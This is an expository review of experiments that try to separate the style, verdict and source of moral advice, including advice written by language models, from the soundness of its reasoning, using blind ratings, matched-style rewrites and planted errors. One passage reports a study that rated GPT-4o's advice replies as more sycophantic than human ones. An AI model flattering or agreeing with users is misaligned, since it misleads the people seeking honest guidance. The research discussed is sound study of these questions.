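# Experimental designs that separate persuasiveness from soundness in moral advice

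## What soundness and persuasiveness mean in moral advice

Moral advice recommends a course of action to someone who is unsure what they ought to do, and usually gives reasons for it. People now ask chatbots like ChatGPT for moral advice, and in several studies they have rated the answers highly. But readers may rate an answer highly because they liked the prose or agreed with the conclusion, so a high rating does not show that the reasoning was good. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have run experiments to separate these influences from the quality of the reasoning.

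Nadia often helps an elderly neighbour, and she is worn out after a hard month at work. She has promised to drive him to a hospital appointment on Saturday. He waited four months for it, and because of her promise he turned down a lift from his niece, who has since left town. Friends now invite Nadia to the coast for the same day. Here are two pieces of advice she might get:

> You should keep your promise. You are tired, a day by the sea would do you good, and wanting one is not selfish, but you can go next weekend. Your neighbour turned down his niece's lift because you had said yes, and without you he loses an appointment he waited four months for.

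> Go to the coast. You are tired, a day by the sea would do you good, and wanting one is not selfish. Your neighbour knows how generous you have been, and anyone who cares about you will understand that plans change. You can make it up to him when you are rested.

Both versions are 54 words long and have the same warm tone. Each sentence of the coast version might be acceptable on its own, but the version omits that the neighbour now has no other way to reach the hospital. Most people who weighed that fact would reverse the recommendation.

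The verdict is the conclusion of the advice, without the reasons for it, such as "keep the promise" or "go to the coast". Reasoning is sound when its premises are true or well supported, its steps support its conclusion, and it leaves out nothing that would change that conclusion. The coast version fails the last of these conditions. Persuasiveness is how far a text moves readers towards its conclusion, whatever the quality of its reasoning. Approval is a favourable rating of the advice, for instance as moral, trustworthy, thoughtful or correct, and a rater is any person or model who gives one. A reader can approve of advice without being persuaded by it. For example, Nadia might find the coast version kind and thoughtful and still drive her neighbour to the hospital.

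Logicians use "sound" more strictly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* explains that a deductive argument is sound only if all its premises are true and their truth would guarantee the conclusion. Hardly any everyday advice meets that standard. Informal logicians, whose field the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* surveys, ask instead whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together enough to support it. They also accept inferences that hold only until some further fact, a "defeater", overturns them. The lost appointment is a defeater for the coast version. Moral premises are awkward even on this looser standard, because it is unclear whether they can be called true or false, and informal logicians tend to judge them by whether they are reasonable.

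Deference is adopting a verdict because the adviser recommends it, rather than because of the reasons offered. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, contrast a physicist with a friend. Most of us believe the physicist about exotic phases of matter without checking anything. When a friend points out that a downhill mountain bike would be slow and uncomfortable on a flat, paved commute, we can see for ourselves that she is right. A person can also change her mind partly for the reasons and partly because she trusts whoever gave them. Many philosophers object to deference in moral matters in particular. Experimenters face a more practical problem, because someone who defers and someone convinced by the reasons can start with the same judgment and reach the same verdict. Belief change, the difference between a person's moral judgment before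 and after reading advice, would then be the same for both.

### Why moral advice is a hard case

Moral advice has no agreed answer key, so an experimenter cannot mark the answer and see whether raters prefer the correct one, as they could with arithmetic. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) treats moral scenarios as close to a worst case for testing whether readers notice broken reasoning, partly because nobody can check the answer independently and partly because readers are tempted to accept whatever agrees with their own moral intuitions.

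*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) argues by analogy with mathematics against using majority opinion in place of the missing answer key. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would credit it with mathematical skill. Likewise, predicting what most people would tell Nadia is a different task from reasoning well about her Saturday.

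Reasonable people also disagree about how much exhaustion should count against keeping a promise, but much of their reasoning can still be assessed. Kilov and colleagues divide moral reasoning into parts that a rater can judge separately from the verdict: picking out the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them, explaining why each matters, combining them into a judgment, and recognising what further information one would need. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, contains 23,018 criteria for good reasoning across 1,000 cases. Experts wrote the criteria, and a second expert reviewed each set. So specialists can write down what good reasoning about a case should contain. It is less certain that other specialists would have written the same criteria, since the reviewers checked a colleague's list instead of writing their own.

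### Flaws that need no moral theory

A reader can spot some defects in moral advice without having a view on whether, say, consequences matter more than duties. Five such defects recur in this field or follow from the definition of soundness, and each could appear in advice to Nadia.

- Contradiction. The adviser tells her that promises bind even when they become inconvenient, and two sentences later that hers has lapsed because it became inconvenient.
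- An invented fact. The adviser assures her that the niece can still do the driving, when the niece has left town.
- A step that does not support the conclusion. "You have helped him for years, so he will not need the appointment."
- An omitted consideration, as in the coast version.
- Different treatment of relevantly similar cases. The adviser sends Nadia to the coast but tells a man with the same promise, the same fatigue and the same stakes to stay, and names no difference between them.

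Park and colleagues use versions of the first four, though they count an unsupported conclusion as a kind of contradiction. An experimenter can detect unequal treatment only by comparing at least two texts. Kilov and colleagues cite examples from earlier work, in which researchers reversed language models' moral verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content.

An omitted consideration is the flaw most open to dispute. All advice leaves out nearly everything, so calling an omission a flaw means claiming that the missing consideration matters, which is already something of a moral claim. People can also dispute which similarities are relevant when comparing cases, but there the adviser can at least name a difference and defend it. With omissions, the experts' own lists of considerations are open to dispute. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), a reanalysis of *MoReBench*,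 attributes part of that benchmark's sceptical finding about language models to the wording and coverage of the experts' criteria. It also recommends that future tests allow more than one reasonable way of working through a case.

One way to narrow the dispute is to pick omissions that count against the advice by its own assumptions. In the coast version, reassuring Nadia that her neighbour will understand would be pointless if his feelings didn't matter. Anyone who accepts that they matter can hardly call his missed appointment irrelevant. An omission that only a strict believer in promise-keeping would notice makes a much worse test item.

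### What approval can respond to

Suppose a hundred raters read both pieces of advice to Nadia, and eighty prefer the one that tells her to keep her promise. They may have noticed the gap in the other piece. But the two pieces also differ in verdict, so raters who simply believe in keeping promises would produce the same result without noticing the gap.

People's approval of moral advice can depend on at least four things: its reasoning, style, verdict and source. To learn which of these affects approval, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the others fixed.

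Landes and colleagues' first study contains both a clean comparison and a mixed one. They gave 189 people in Britain six everyday dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by the language model GPT-4o. Some participants read advice favouring the altruistic option and others read advice favouring the egoistic one. Within each group, some believed that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a human with a doctorate in philosophy. The wording was identical under both labels, so any difference between them must come from the source. The label made no detectable difference to people's moral judgments or to how good they thought the advice was. But they rated the adviser as more reliable when they thought it was human (57.6 out of 100) than when they thought it was a machine (51.1).

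The comparison between altruistic and egoistic advice is much harder to interpret. Participants rated the quality of the altruistic advice at 78.9 and the egoistic advice at 39.2. The gap may reflect approval of the altruistic verdict, but the reasoning differed as well. In one dilemma, a seller has agreed to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds that strangers online would pay $300. The egoistic advice emphasizes the extra money and includes an assurance that the uncle will understand, but it omits the seller's promise to him. Some participants may have rated it lower because of that omission. The study's purpose was to find out what changes people's minds, and its ratings don't show whether participants disliked the selfish verdicts or noticed the missing reasons.

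Style causes a similar problem whenever the texts come from different authors. Kilov and colleagues asked members of the public to compare moral reasoning by language models with reasoning by people. They acknowledge that differences in style may have swayed the raters, and propose having a model rephrase the human answers, or the reverse. This produces a matched-style rewrite, which keeps the reasoning of the original text but matches the length, tone and wording of the text it is compared with.

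An experimenter can hold the verdict fixed because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Both texts could tell Nadia to keep her promise, one for the reasons above and the other because her neighbour once lent her a ladder. This is harder when the flaw is an omission. If the missing consideration is truly decisive, restoring it changes the verdict, so the sound and flawed texts reach different verdicts. Park and colleagues avoid the problem by cutting a premise or a step from the reasoning without changing the verdict. That comparison is fair, but it tests a somewhat different flaw, in which the reasons no longer establish the conclusion, though the conclusion may be correct.

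### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The share of planted errors that a rater catches is a misleading measure of how well the rater detects flawed advice. Suppose a study uses 100 pieces of advice. Fifty contain a planted error, a flaw that the experimenters put into otherwise acceptable reasoning so that they know it is there. The other fifty are clean controls, which have the same reasoning without the planted error. If Anna flags all 100 as flawed, she catches every error, but her flags give no information about which texts are flawed.

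The hit rate is the share of flawed texts that a rater flags as flawed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean texts that the rater wrongly flags. Anna scores 1 on both. Three other invented raters do better:

| Rater | Flawed texts flagged | Clean texts flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ben | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.03 |
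| Chloe | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 |
| Dev | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 |

The last column is sensitivity, which measures how well a rater tells flawed from clean texts:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, below which a proportion p of the curve lies, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through an example with a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085, which have z values of 1.5 and −0.5 and give a d′ of 2. A d′ of 0 means that the rater cannot tell the two kinds of text apart. The formula gives no value for Anna, whose rates are both 1, because z(1) is infinite. Most researchers set d′ to 0 in that case.

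Dev is the better judge, even though he misses half the errors and has a far lower hit rate than Ben. Ben's extra hits come from his response bias, a readiness to flag errors whether or not they are present. In the model behind the formula, each text gives the rater a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong, and the rater flags an error once that impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impression from flawed texts and the average from clean ones, while response bias depends on where the rater sets the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of jury instructions, where the wording about reasonable doubt changes how willing jurors are to convict but not how well they can tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

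The separation depends on the assumption that impressions from flawed and clean texts both follow bell curves with the same spread. Researchers can test this assumption with confidence ratings, but not with plain yes-or-no answers.

Research on logic puzzles shows why the distinction matters for advice. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, people judged whether short arguments were logically valid. When the conclusion was believable, they accepted 92 per cent of the valid arguments and 92 per cent of the invalid ones. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 46 per cent and 8 per cent. At face value, these figures suggest that people could not tell whether a conclusion followed when they agreed with it. However, *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believability mostly makes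 people readier to accept an argument. It does not generally change how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones, although its effect seems to vary with a person's reasoning ability.

A rater who misses an error in advice she agrees with might likewise be unable to see it, or she might notice a problem but be less willing to report it. Her hit rate would fall in both cases, and only her answers to control advice that contains no errors could show which had happened. It is an open question whether the result for logic puzzles carries over to moral advice, since people care about promises and have little at stake in a syllogism about cigarettes.

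## Blind ratings of AI moral advice and the effect of style

The best-known experiments on AI moral advice measure approval. People read moral texts by a language model and by human writers, usually without knowing which is which, and say which they think is better. They have mostly preferred the language model's texts, but it is hard to tell how much of that preference is due to writing style. The experiments also contain no planted errors, so a hit rate or false-alarm rate can't be calculated from them.

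### What the raters preferred

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed American adults ten pairs of short passages. In each pair, GPT-4 wrote one passage and a student in an introductory philosophy course wrote the other, both explaining why the same act was or was not wrong. Five pairs were about moral offences, such as holding a passerby at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The other five were about acts that only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The passages are moral evaluations rather than advice, because nobody in them is deciding what to do.

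Of the 299 people who finished the survey, the researchers analysed the 286 who passed its attention and comprehension checks. Participants answered ten questions about each pair, such as which passage they agreed with more and which author seemed more virtuous, and they could also state no preference. GPT-4's lead on a question is the number of pairs in which a participant chose GPT-4 minus the number in which they chose the student. For example, a participant who chose GPT-4 six times, the student three times and neither once would give GPT-4 a lead of 3. The lead averaged 2.96 pairs out of ten for intelligence, 2.40 for rationality, 2.10 for agreement, 1.54 for trustworthiness and 1.17 for virtue. Neither side led on compassion. The preference was widespread but mild. Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect (r = 0.64), but that statistic mostly reflects how consistently participants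 favoured GPT-4 rather than how strongly.

A professional ethicist is a stronger opponent than introductory philosophy students, even when researchers pick the best answers from a pool of 68 students and take GPT-4's first answer every time. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 501 American adults first rated explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo slightly above those of other participants. Then 900 people judged advice from GPT-4o and from Appiah on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but there was no significant difference on nuance.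 That exception is interesting because nuance is probably the closest of these measures to whether advice covers everything that matters.

In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that people who read quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about at length. He thought it wrongheaded to treat averaged casual judgments as more reliable than Appiah's own. Marcus is right that the ratings do not show Appiah's advice to be worse. But Appiah's reputation isn't proof that it was better, and the study did not independently check the reasoning, which could have settled the question.

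Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also compared a language model with Appiah, and they tried to remove the difference in style. In autumn 2023 they gave GPT-4 one of his replies to imitate and asked it for advice on 20 dilemmas, all published in the newspaper after GPT-4's release. (They point out that GPT-4o's training data may overlap in time with some of the dilemmas that Dillion and colleagues used.) Their raters, a mix of lay people, business students and ethics experts, found the two advisers about equally useful when scoring one piece of advice at a time, but chose GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time when they had to pick between the two.

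This narrower result may not be due to the imitation, because the model, the dilemmas and the question put to raters had also changed. One sample reply also gives a model little of a columnist's style to imitate. Christian Terwiesch told Scientific American that the appeal of a model's moral advice is hard to separate from its delivery.

All these scores are out of date, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out in 2023 and 2024 and people now use much newer models. The preference for AI advice may have lasted, as *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a similar preference for whole conversations.

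### Actual authors and believed authors

Only seven of Aharoni and colleagues' participants guessed unprompted that a machine had written some of the passages. Once participants knew, 80 per cent identified GPT-4's passage in more than half of the pairs. People can evidently recognise GPT-4's writing when they look for it, so their ratings could also depend on who they think wrote a passage.

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) recorded both who wrote each answer and who raters thought wrote it. Thirty people and two models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and davinci-003, responded to 60 scenarios with a yes or no and a short justification. Some scenarios had no moral stakes, such as when to buy a computer. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, like turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one, or "personal" ones, like pushing somebody off a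 bridge to stop it. Between February and May 2024, 230 new participants judged about 46 answers each. They guessed whether each answer came from a human or an AI, and said whether they agreed with the yes or no and with the justification. Unlike Aharoni and colleagues' participants, they knew from the start that some answers came from AI.

When answers were grouped by true author, participants agreed more with humans in non-moral scenarios, equally with humans and models in impersonal dilemmas, and more with models in personal dilemmas, though this last preference was significant only for davinci-003. When answers were grouped by guessed author, participants agreed more with the supposed humans in all three kinds of scenario. They guessed correctly 64 per cent of the time in the set with davinci-002's answers and 71 per cent in the set with davinci-003's, so they could prefer a model's answer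 to a personal dilemma while believing a human wrote it.

Garcia and colleagues describe the second pattern as a bias against AI. But they did not assign participants' beliefs about the source, and participants may have attributed answers to a machine because they disliked them. Landes and colleagues randomly assigned labels to identical advice and found no detectable effect on how good people thought the advice was. The tasks differed enough that both findings could be right, but only randomly assigned labels can show that a belief about the source changes the rating.

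The agreement score for the personal dilemmas is also hard to interpret because it averages agreement with the yes or no and agreement with the justification. In these dilemmas, davinci-003 endorsed sacrificing one person for several less often than the human writers did, and most people are reluctant to endorse it. Participants tended to agree with justifications containing "murder" and to disagree with those containing "lives" and "save", the vocabulary of costs and benefits. They may have agreed with davinci-003 simply because it gave the answer they would have given. This is hard to tell because, as Garcia and colleagues acknowledge, they did not classify the answers by the kind of moral view behind them.

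### Length, polish and reasons at once

In the pair of passages about the man with the gun, the student wrote that the man hurt an innocent person and robbed someone hard-working to feed an addiction. GPT-4's passage cited a threat to the victim's life, a violation of his right to safety and autonomy, and a cycle of addiction that the drug money would prolong. A rater might prefer GPT-4's passage because a right to safety is a better reason than the victim's diligence, or because the passage is longer and more polished.

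Across the ten pairs, GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, making GPT-4's 25 per cent longer. Aharoni and colleagues had already narrowed the gap by capping GPT-4 at 600 characters, correcting the grammar on both sides, and deleting phrases like "in my opinion", which began almost all of GPT-4's answers. They deliberately left the remaining difference so that the passages would resemble what people actually get from a chatbot. That is sensible for studying what people will approve of, but it makes it much harder to find out why they approve. When the researchers later asked participants how the two kinds of passage had differed, 70 per cent mentioned word choice and 70 per cent mentioned length.

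Nobody had established whether the reasoning in either passage was sound. In the scenario as printed in the paper, the man follows a passerby and holds him at gunpoint, hoping to get money for drugs. The scenario does not mention that the victim worked hard or that the man got any money. The student asserted both, and GPT-4's passage also refers to stolen money, so each passage has at least one premise that the printed scenario does not support. The ten questions were about qualities like fairness and trustworthiness, and a participant who noticed these premises could easily have given the same answers as one who did not.

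Aharoni et al. and Dillion et al. both conclude that the models they tested pass the "comparative Moral Turing Test", which Colin Allen et al. proposed in 2000. A machine passes this test if judges find its moral answers at least as good as a human's, so a fluent adviser with unsound reasoning could pass it.

Readers can approve of advice while noticing a fault in it. In a small follow-up to the main study in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), three of its authors rated replies to 20 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. They rated GPT-4o's replies higher than the top-rated human comments on every measure of quality, but also as more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter or agree with the person asking.

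In November 2025, *Scientific Reports* published a reply to Aharoni and colleagues' experiment, which had appeared in the same journal. The reply's title, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes GPT-4's advantage to style. The abstract summarizes the original experiment but gives no method or figures to support that claim, so based on the abstract alone, the claim is only a plausible hypothesis. Aharoni and colleagues had raised the same possibility in 2024, when they asked for a repeat of the experiment with more closely matched texts.

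Researchers could instead adjust for style statistically. *WorldPM* (2025), a paper on models that predict which of two answers people will prefer, corrects for length and formatting in this way and finds that length matters more. This method doesn't require writing new texts, but it needs many existing ones, and ten pairs are too few. It also corrects only for features that somebody has measured. Moral advice is often longer because it contains more reasons, and correcting for length then also removes some of the effect of those reasons on the ratings.

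### Rewriting both texts in one style

A matched-style rewrite changes the texts themselves. The rephrasing that Kilov and colleagues suggested separates style from reasoning only if someone writes down the reasoning before the rephrasing and checks it afterwards. The pair about the man with the gun could illustrate this.

First, someone who does not know who wrote which passage lists the claims in each one and how they connect:

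| Student's passage | GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| The act was wrong because the man hurt an innocent person. | The act was wrong. The man used force and intimidation to threaten a passerby's life. |
| He affected the victim immensely, whether or not he fired. | This violated the passerby's right to safety and autonomy. |
| His intentions were wrong from the beginning. | He intended to spend the stolen money on drugs. |
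| He robbed a hard-working person just to feed his addiction. | This made the consequences worse, because it perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm. |

The unsupported claims stay on the list. If the rewriter dropped "hard-working", the student's reasoning would become sounder, and the comparison would no longer be with what the student wrote.

A writer or a language model then puts both sets of claims into the same register and length. The originals have 46 and 58 words. These versions have 47 each, the student's first:

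> This was wrong because the man hurt an innocent person. Even if he never fired the gun, he still affected his victim enormously. His intentions were wrong from the start: he robbed someone hard-working of his money, and did it just to pay for a drug habit.

> This was wrong. The man used force and fear to threaten a passerby's life, which violated the passerby's right to be safe and make his own choices. He also meant to spend the stolen money on drugs, which does further harm by feeding a cycle of addiction.

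Rewriting both texts is better than rewriting one to resemble the other, because raters might react to traces of the rewriting. *Fairness or Fluency* (2026), which studies language models as judges, uses an extreme version of this method on short factual answers. A model rewrites two competing answers in the style of a third text, and the results must be identical except for the few words that give the answer. Two pieces of moral reasoning cannot be made this similar, because most of their words help state a reason.

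Next, checkers compare each original with its rewrite, without knowing who wrote the original or what the experimenters expect to find. They report any claim that the rewriter added, dropped, strengthened or weakened, and any step in the reasoning that no longer follows. If the second version above had said that everybody has a right to be safe, a checker should have rejected it, because GPT-4's passage mentions only this passerby's right. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), two annotators compared 320 scientific ideas with restyled versions and judged that 93.1 per cent had kept their substance. At that rate, one or two of the 20 rewrites in a repeat of Aharoni and colleagues' experiment would change the reasoning, and the experimenters would have to replace them before the rating began.

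Finally, new raters judge the pairs, each randomly assigned to either the originals or the rewrites. Suppose 65 of 100 raters prefer GPT-4's original passage but only 52 of another 100 prefer its rewrite. Style would then account for most of the original's lead over an even split. A hundred raters per group is too few for one pair, though, because the 13-point drop has a standard error of about 7 points. If 64 still preferred the rewrite, the lead would come from something the rewriting didn't change. In this pair, that could be the reasons or some remaining difference in style, but is unlikely to be the verdict, since both passages condemn the act.

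Experimenters can test for remaining style differences by asking a separate group which text is better written, or which one a machine wrote. It also helps to know that the measure would detect a style difference if there were one. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, ran such a check on language models that review scientific papers. The models barely distinguished between native-like and non-native-like versions of the same paper. When the researchers told them to give weight to linguistic style, one model favored the native-like version 6.8 times as often as the other version. The versions therefore did differ in style, which made the earlier lack of preference informative.

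Even an unambiguous result from all these steps would not establish whether the advice is sound. Both rewrites above keep their unsupported premises, so a rater who prefers one for its reasons may still be preferring bad reasons.

### The closest attempt so far

Garcia and colleagues came close to this procedure when they had GPT-3.5 "humanize" the answers from davinci-002. They told it to keep the meaning, use simple language, avoid abstract concepts, stay under 120 characters, make occasional spelling mistakes and take its phrasing from three human examples. The rewritten answers matched the human ones in length and number of typos. Detection fell below 60 per cent, and participants no longer preferred the model's answers in personal dilemmas.

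This looks like evidence that the preference had been for style, and Garcia and colleagues suggest that linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable people find a moral judgment. One reason to doubt this is that participants had shown no significant preference for davinci-002's original answers. The statistical test also included the answers from davinci-003, which nobody had rewritten. Finally, length and typos did not predict agreement in any of the three sets of texts. If participants did not care about those features, changing them should have had little effect.

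The rewriting may also have removed reasons. One of davinci-002's answers, about killing a son to save the rest of a family, runs to more than 300 characters. Its reasons are that killing is never an appropriate solution, that human life is inherently valuable, and that nobody should have to make such a decision. Fitting all three into 120 characters without abstract concepts would be difficult. Garcia and colleagues compared the length and typos of the new answers with those of the human ones, but they do not report asking anyone whether the new answers still contained the original reasons.

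### Words that carry both style and meaning

Aharoni and colleagues note that style and content may be hard to separate even in principle, because readers use word choice to work out what a message means. In the advice to Nadia, for example, "Your neighbour turned down his niece's lift because you had said yes" implies that she is partly responsible for his position. Without "because", the two facts might be a coincidence, and the sentence loses much of its moral point. Hedges also change the content, since "he can find another lift" is a different premise from "he can probably find another lift".

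Macharla Vasu and colleagues faced this problem when they had a model rewrite papers to sound more or less confident, which affected the scores that model reviewers gave. They told the rewriting model to change the confidence a text expresses but not the strength of its claims. This distinction is reasonable but hard to maintain. In their own sample passage, papers in different styles "invariably" differ in content in the confident version but only "tend" to differ in the cautious one, which weakens the claim from always to usually. The cautious rewrites scored 0.895 out of 1 on an automatic measure of factual consistency, and 0.935 when the researchers excluded hedging and boosting expressions from the comparison. The measure apparently counted some of the hedges as content, which may be correct.

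An experimenter can answer this objection by treating every doubtful word as content. Words like "because", "unless" and "probably" go on the list of claims and connections, and the rewriter may not add or remove them. Length, vocabulary, sentence rhythm and polish can still change. The student's rewrite above has a colon between the bad intentions and the robbery, where the original has only a dash, because "since" would have spelled out a connection that the student left to the reader. Keeping these words fixed leaves some real effects of style out of the comparison, so the experiment will tend to underestimate how much style matters. To measure the effect of a connective, an experimenter can compare ratings of the passage with and without it.

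Style is especially hard to separate from content in moral advice, because much of the warmth consists of moral claims. When an adviser tells Nadia that wanting a day by the sea is not selfish, the sentence comforts her and also makes a judgment that could be false. Moral vocabulary raises the same problem. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o's advice contained more moral and more positive language than Appiah's, and that this could explain part of its higher ratings. Positive wording may be mostly tone, but a word like "unfair" can be the whole reason for a verdict, so an experimenter who removed such words to match the two advisers' style would also remove reasoning.

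## Planted errors in moral reasoning

Readers who approve of flawed moral advice may have missed the flaw, or they may have noticed it and not minded. To tell which, an experimenter can plant a flaw and ask readers whether they saw anything wrong. Park and colleagues (November 2025, later revised) asked 800 people this question about the reasoning in 400 moral scenarios.

### One flaw at a time

The researchers took 400 scenarios from a benchmark called MORALISE, 200 labelled "acceptable" and 200 labelled "unacceptable". Each scenario paired a picture with a short description of a social situation. For each one, GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, wrote two versions of step-by-step reasoning, one ending in a verdict that matched the benchmark's label and one ending in a verdict that contradicted it. The labels only record what the benchmark's annotators agreed on, so a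 verdict that matches the label is not necessarily correct.

The researchers needed clean reasoning before they could damage it. GPT-5.2 screened each text for errors, two annotators checked all of them, and GPT-4V rewrote those that failed. A model then scored each sentence by how much the verdict depended on it, and the researchers edited one of the sentences that mattered. They planted three types of error:

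- For an omission, they deleted the sentence and smoothed over the gap.
- For a contradiction, they rewrote the sentence to deny what it had originally claimed, so that it clashed with another step.
- For an invention, which Park and colleagues call a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported.

Suppose the clean reasoning for Nadia has four steps. Her neighbour turned down his niece's lift because of Nadia's promise, he has no other way to reach the hospital, he would therefore lose an appointment he waited four months for, and so Nadia should keep her promise. With an omission, the reasoning would lack the step about having no other way. With a contradiction, it would include the claim that he can easily get there alone, but also the claim that he would lose the appointment without her. With an invention, it might include the detail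 that his doctor has forbidden him to take taxis. All three versions would still end with the advice that Nadia should keep her promise.

A model judge checked that each edited text contained the intended type of error and no other, and the researchers redid any edit that failed. In a sample of 120 edited texts, two annotators found the intended error in 95.8 per cent and an unintended one in 3.3 per cent.

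ROSCOE, an automatic measure of reasoning quality, separated the two kinds of error less clearly. Omissions worsened its score for missing steps by 2.38 standard deviations and barely changed its score for self-consistency. Contradictions worsened self-consistency by 1.04 standard deviations, but they also worsened the score for missing steps by 1.24. Park and colleagues had expected some overlap, since a sentence changed to say the opposite no longer supports the conclusion. Some readers who flagged a contradiction may therefore have noticed the missing support rather than the contradiction itself.

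### What readers flagged

Each participant read one text and then answered three questions in a fixed order. The first was "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how willing they would be to trust the system to make similar judgments. The median participant took 6.8 minutes, so most people were not just clicking through.

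Park and colleagues analysed the flagging rates directly, but it is easy to calculate d′ from them by comparing each type of error with the clean texts:

| Text | Flagged as flawed | d′ | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

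Readers flagged texts with omissions more than twice as often as clean texts, but omissions were still much harder to detect than the other errors. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a reader who saw a clean text and a flawed one side by side would pick out the flawed one about 70 per cent of the time with a d′ of 0.75, and about 86 per cent of the time with a d′ of 1.51.

These values describe the readers as a group, because someone who reads a single text can score a hit or a false alarm but has no rate for either. Pooling everyone's answers can make people look less sensitive than they are. For example, half the readers might be reluctant to complain and flag 50 per cent of flawed texts and 2 per cent of clean ones, while the other half complain readily and flag 98 per cent of flawed texts and 50 per cent of clean ones. Every reader would have a d′ of about 2, but together they would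 flag 74 per cent of flawed texts and 26 per cent of clean ones, which gives a d′ of only 1.29.

Pooled rates can also hide large differences in ability between readers. The result for omissions would be roughly the same whether 28 per cent of readers always noticed the missing step and the rest flagged those texts no more often than clean ones, or all readers had the same weak ability to notice it.

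Measuring individual sensitivity requires each person to judge several flawed and several sound texts. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) asked people whether others in an online interaction were AI or human, then calculated a d′ for each participant and compared it with traits such as AI literacy. Park and colleagues used one text per person so that experience with one error could not affect how people read the next, but this means we cannot tell whether some people are reliably good at spotting unsound moral reasoning.

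The comparison with clean texts also has a weakness. The researchers gave each scenario either one type of error or none, so the clean and flawed texts that participants judged were about different scenarios. These differences probably mostly cancel out across 400 scenarios, but the researchers would have had a true control for each flawed text if they had shown other participants the clean version they made it from.

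### How the verdict affected flagging and trust

Agreement and trust were closely correlated (r = 0.82), and people who flagged an error tended to report less of both. Park and colleagues take this to mean that trust mostly reflects whether people share the verdict. Their appendix splits the results by verdict, which allows a closer look. Here each d′ compares the flawed texts with clean texts that have the same kind of verdict:

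| Verdict | Text | Flagged | d′ | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the label | Clean | 4% | – | 5.86 | 4.45 |
| | Omission | 31% | 1.25 | 5.15 | 3.72 |
| | Contradiction | 55% | 1.88 | 4.62 | 3.10 |
| | Invention | 51% | 1.78 | 4.68 | 3.02 |
| Contradicts the label | Clean | 27% | – | 2.54 | 1.97 |
| | Omission | 48% | 0.56 | 2.81 | 1.98 |
| | Contradiction | 82% | 1.53 | 2.45 | 1.55 |
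| | Invention | 78% | 1.39 | 2.07 | 1.43 |

The verdict had the largest effect on trust. When the reasoning had no planted errors, average trust was 4.45 for popular verdicts and 1.97 for unpopular ones. Flaws also lowered trust when the verdict was popular, to 3.10 for a contradiction and 3.72 for an omission. When the verdict was unpopular, trust was already so low that flaws could hardly reduce it further. Park and colleagues say omissions left agreement and trust largely unchanged, which is true of the overall averages but not of texts with popular verdicts.

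The flagging rates fit the pattern that Trippas and colleagues found with logic puzzles. When the verdict was popular, people flagged fewer errors but also raised far fewer false alarms. So a popular verdict made them less ready to report an error, but there is no sign that it made them worse at telling flawed reasoning from clean. Their d′ was higher for popular verdicts, though that difference is fragile. If the groups were equal in size, about four people (4 per cent) flagged clean texts with popular verdicts. Had eight done so, the advantage for contradictions would have vanished.

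Some of the false alarms on unpopular verdicts may not have been mistakes. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants treated their disagreement with a verdict as evidence of an error in the reasoning. That is probably right, but a "clean" text in this experiment was only free of the three planted error types and could still be unsound. The annotators checked that each clean text contained every critical step from the picture to the verdict, which does not establish that it contained every consideration against the verdict. If most people reject a conclusion, the reasoning for it has quite possibly left something out.

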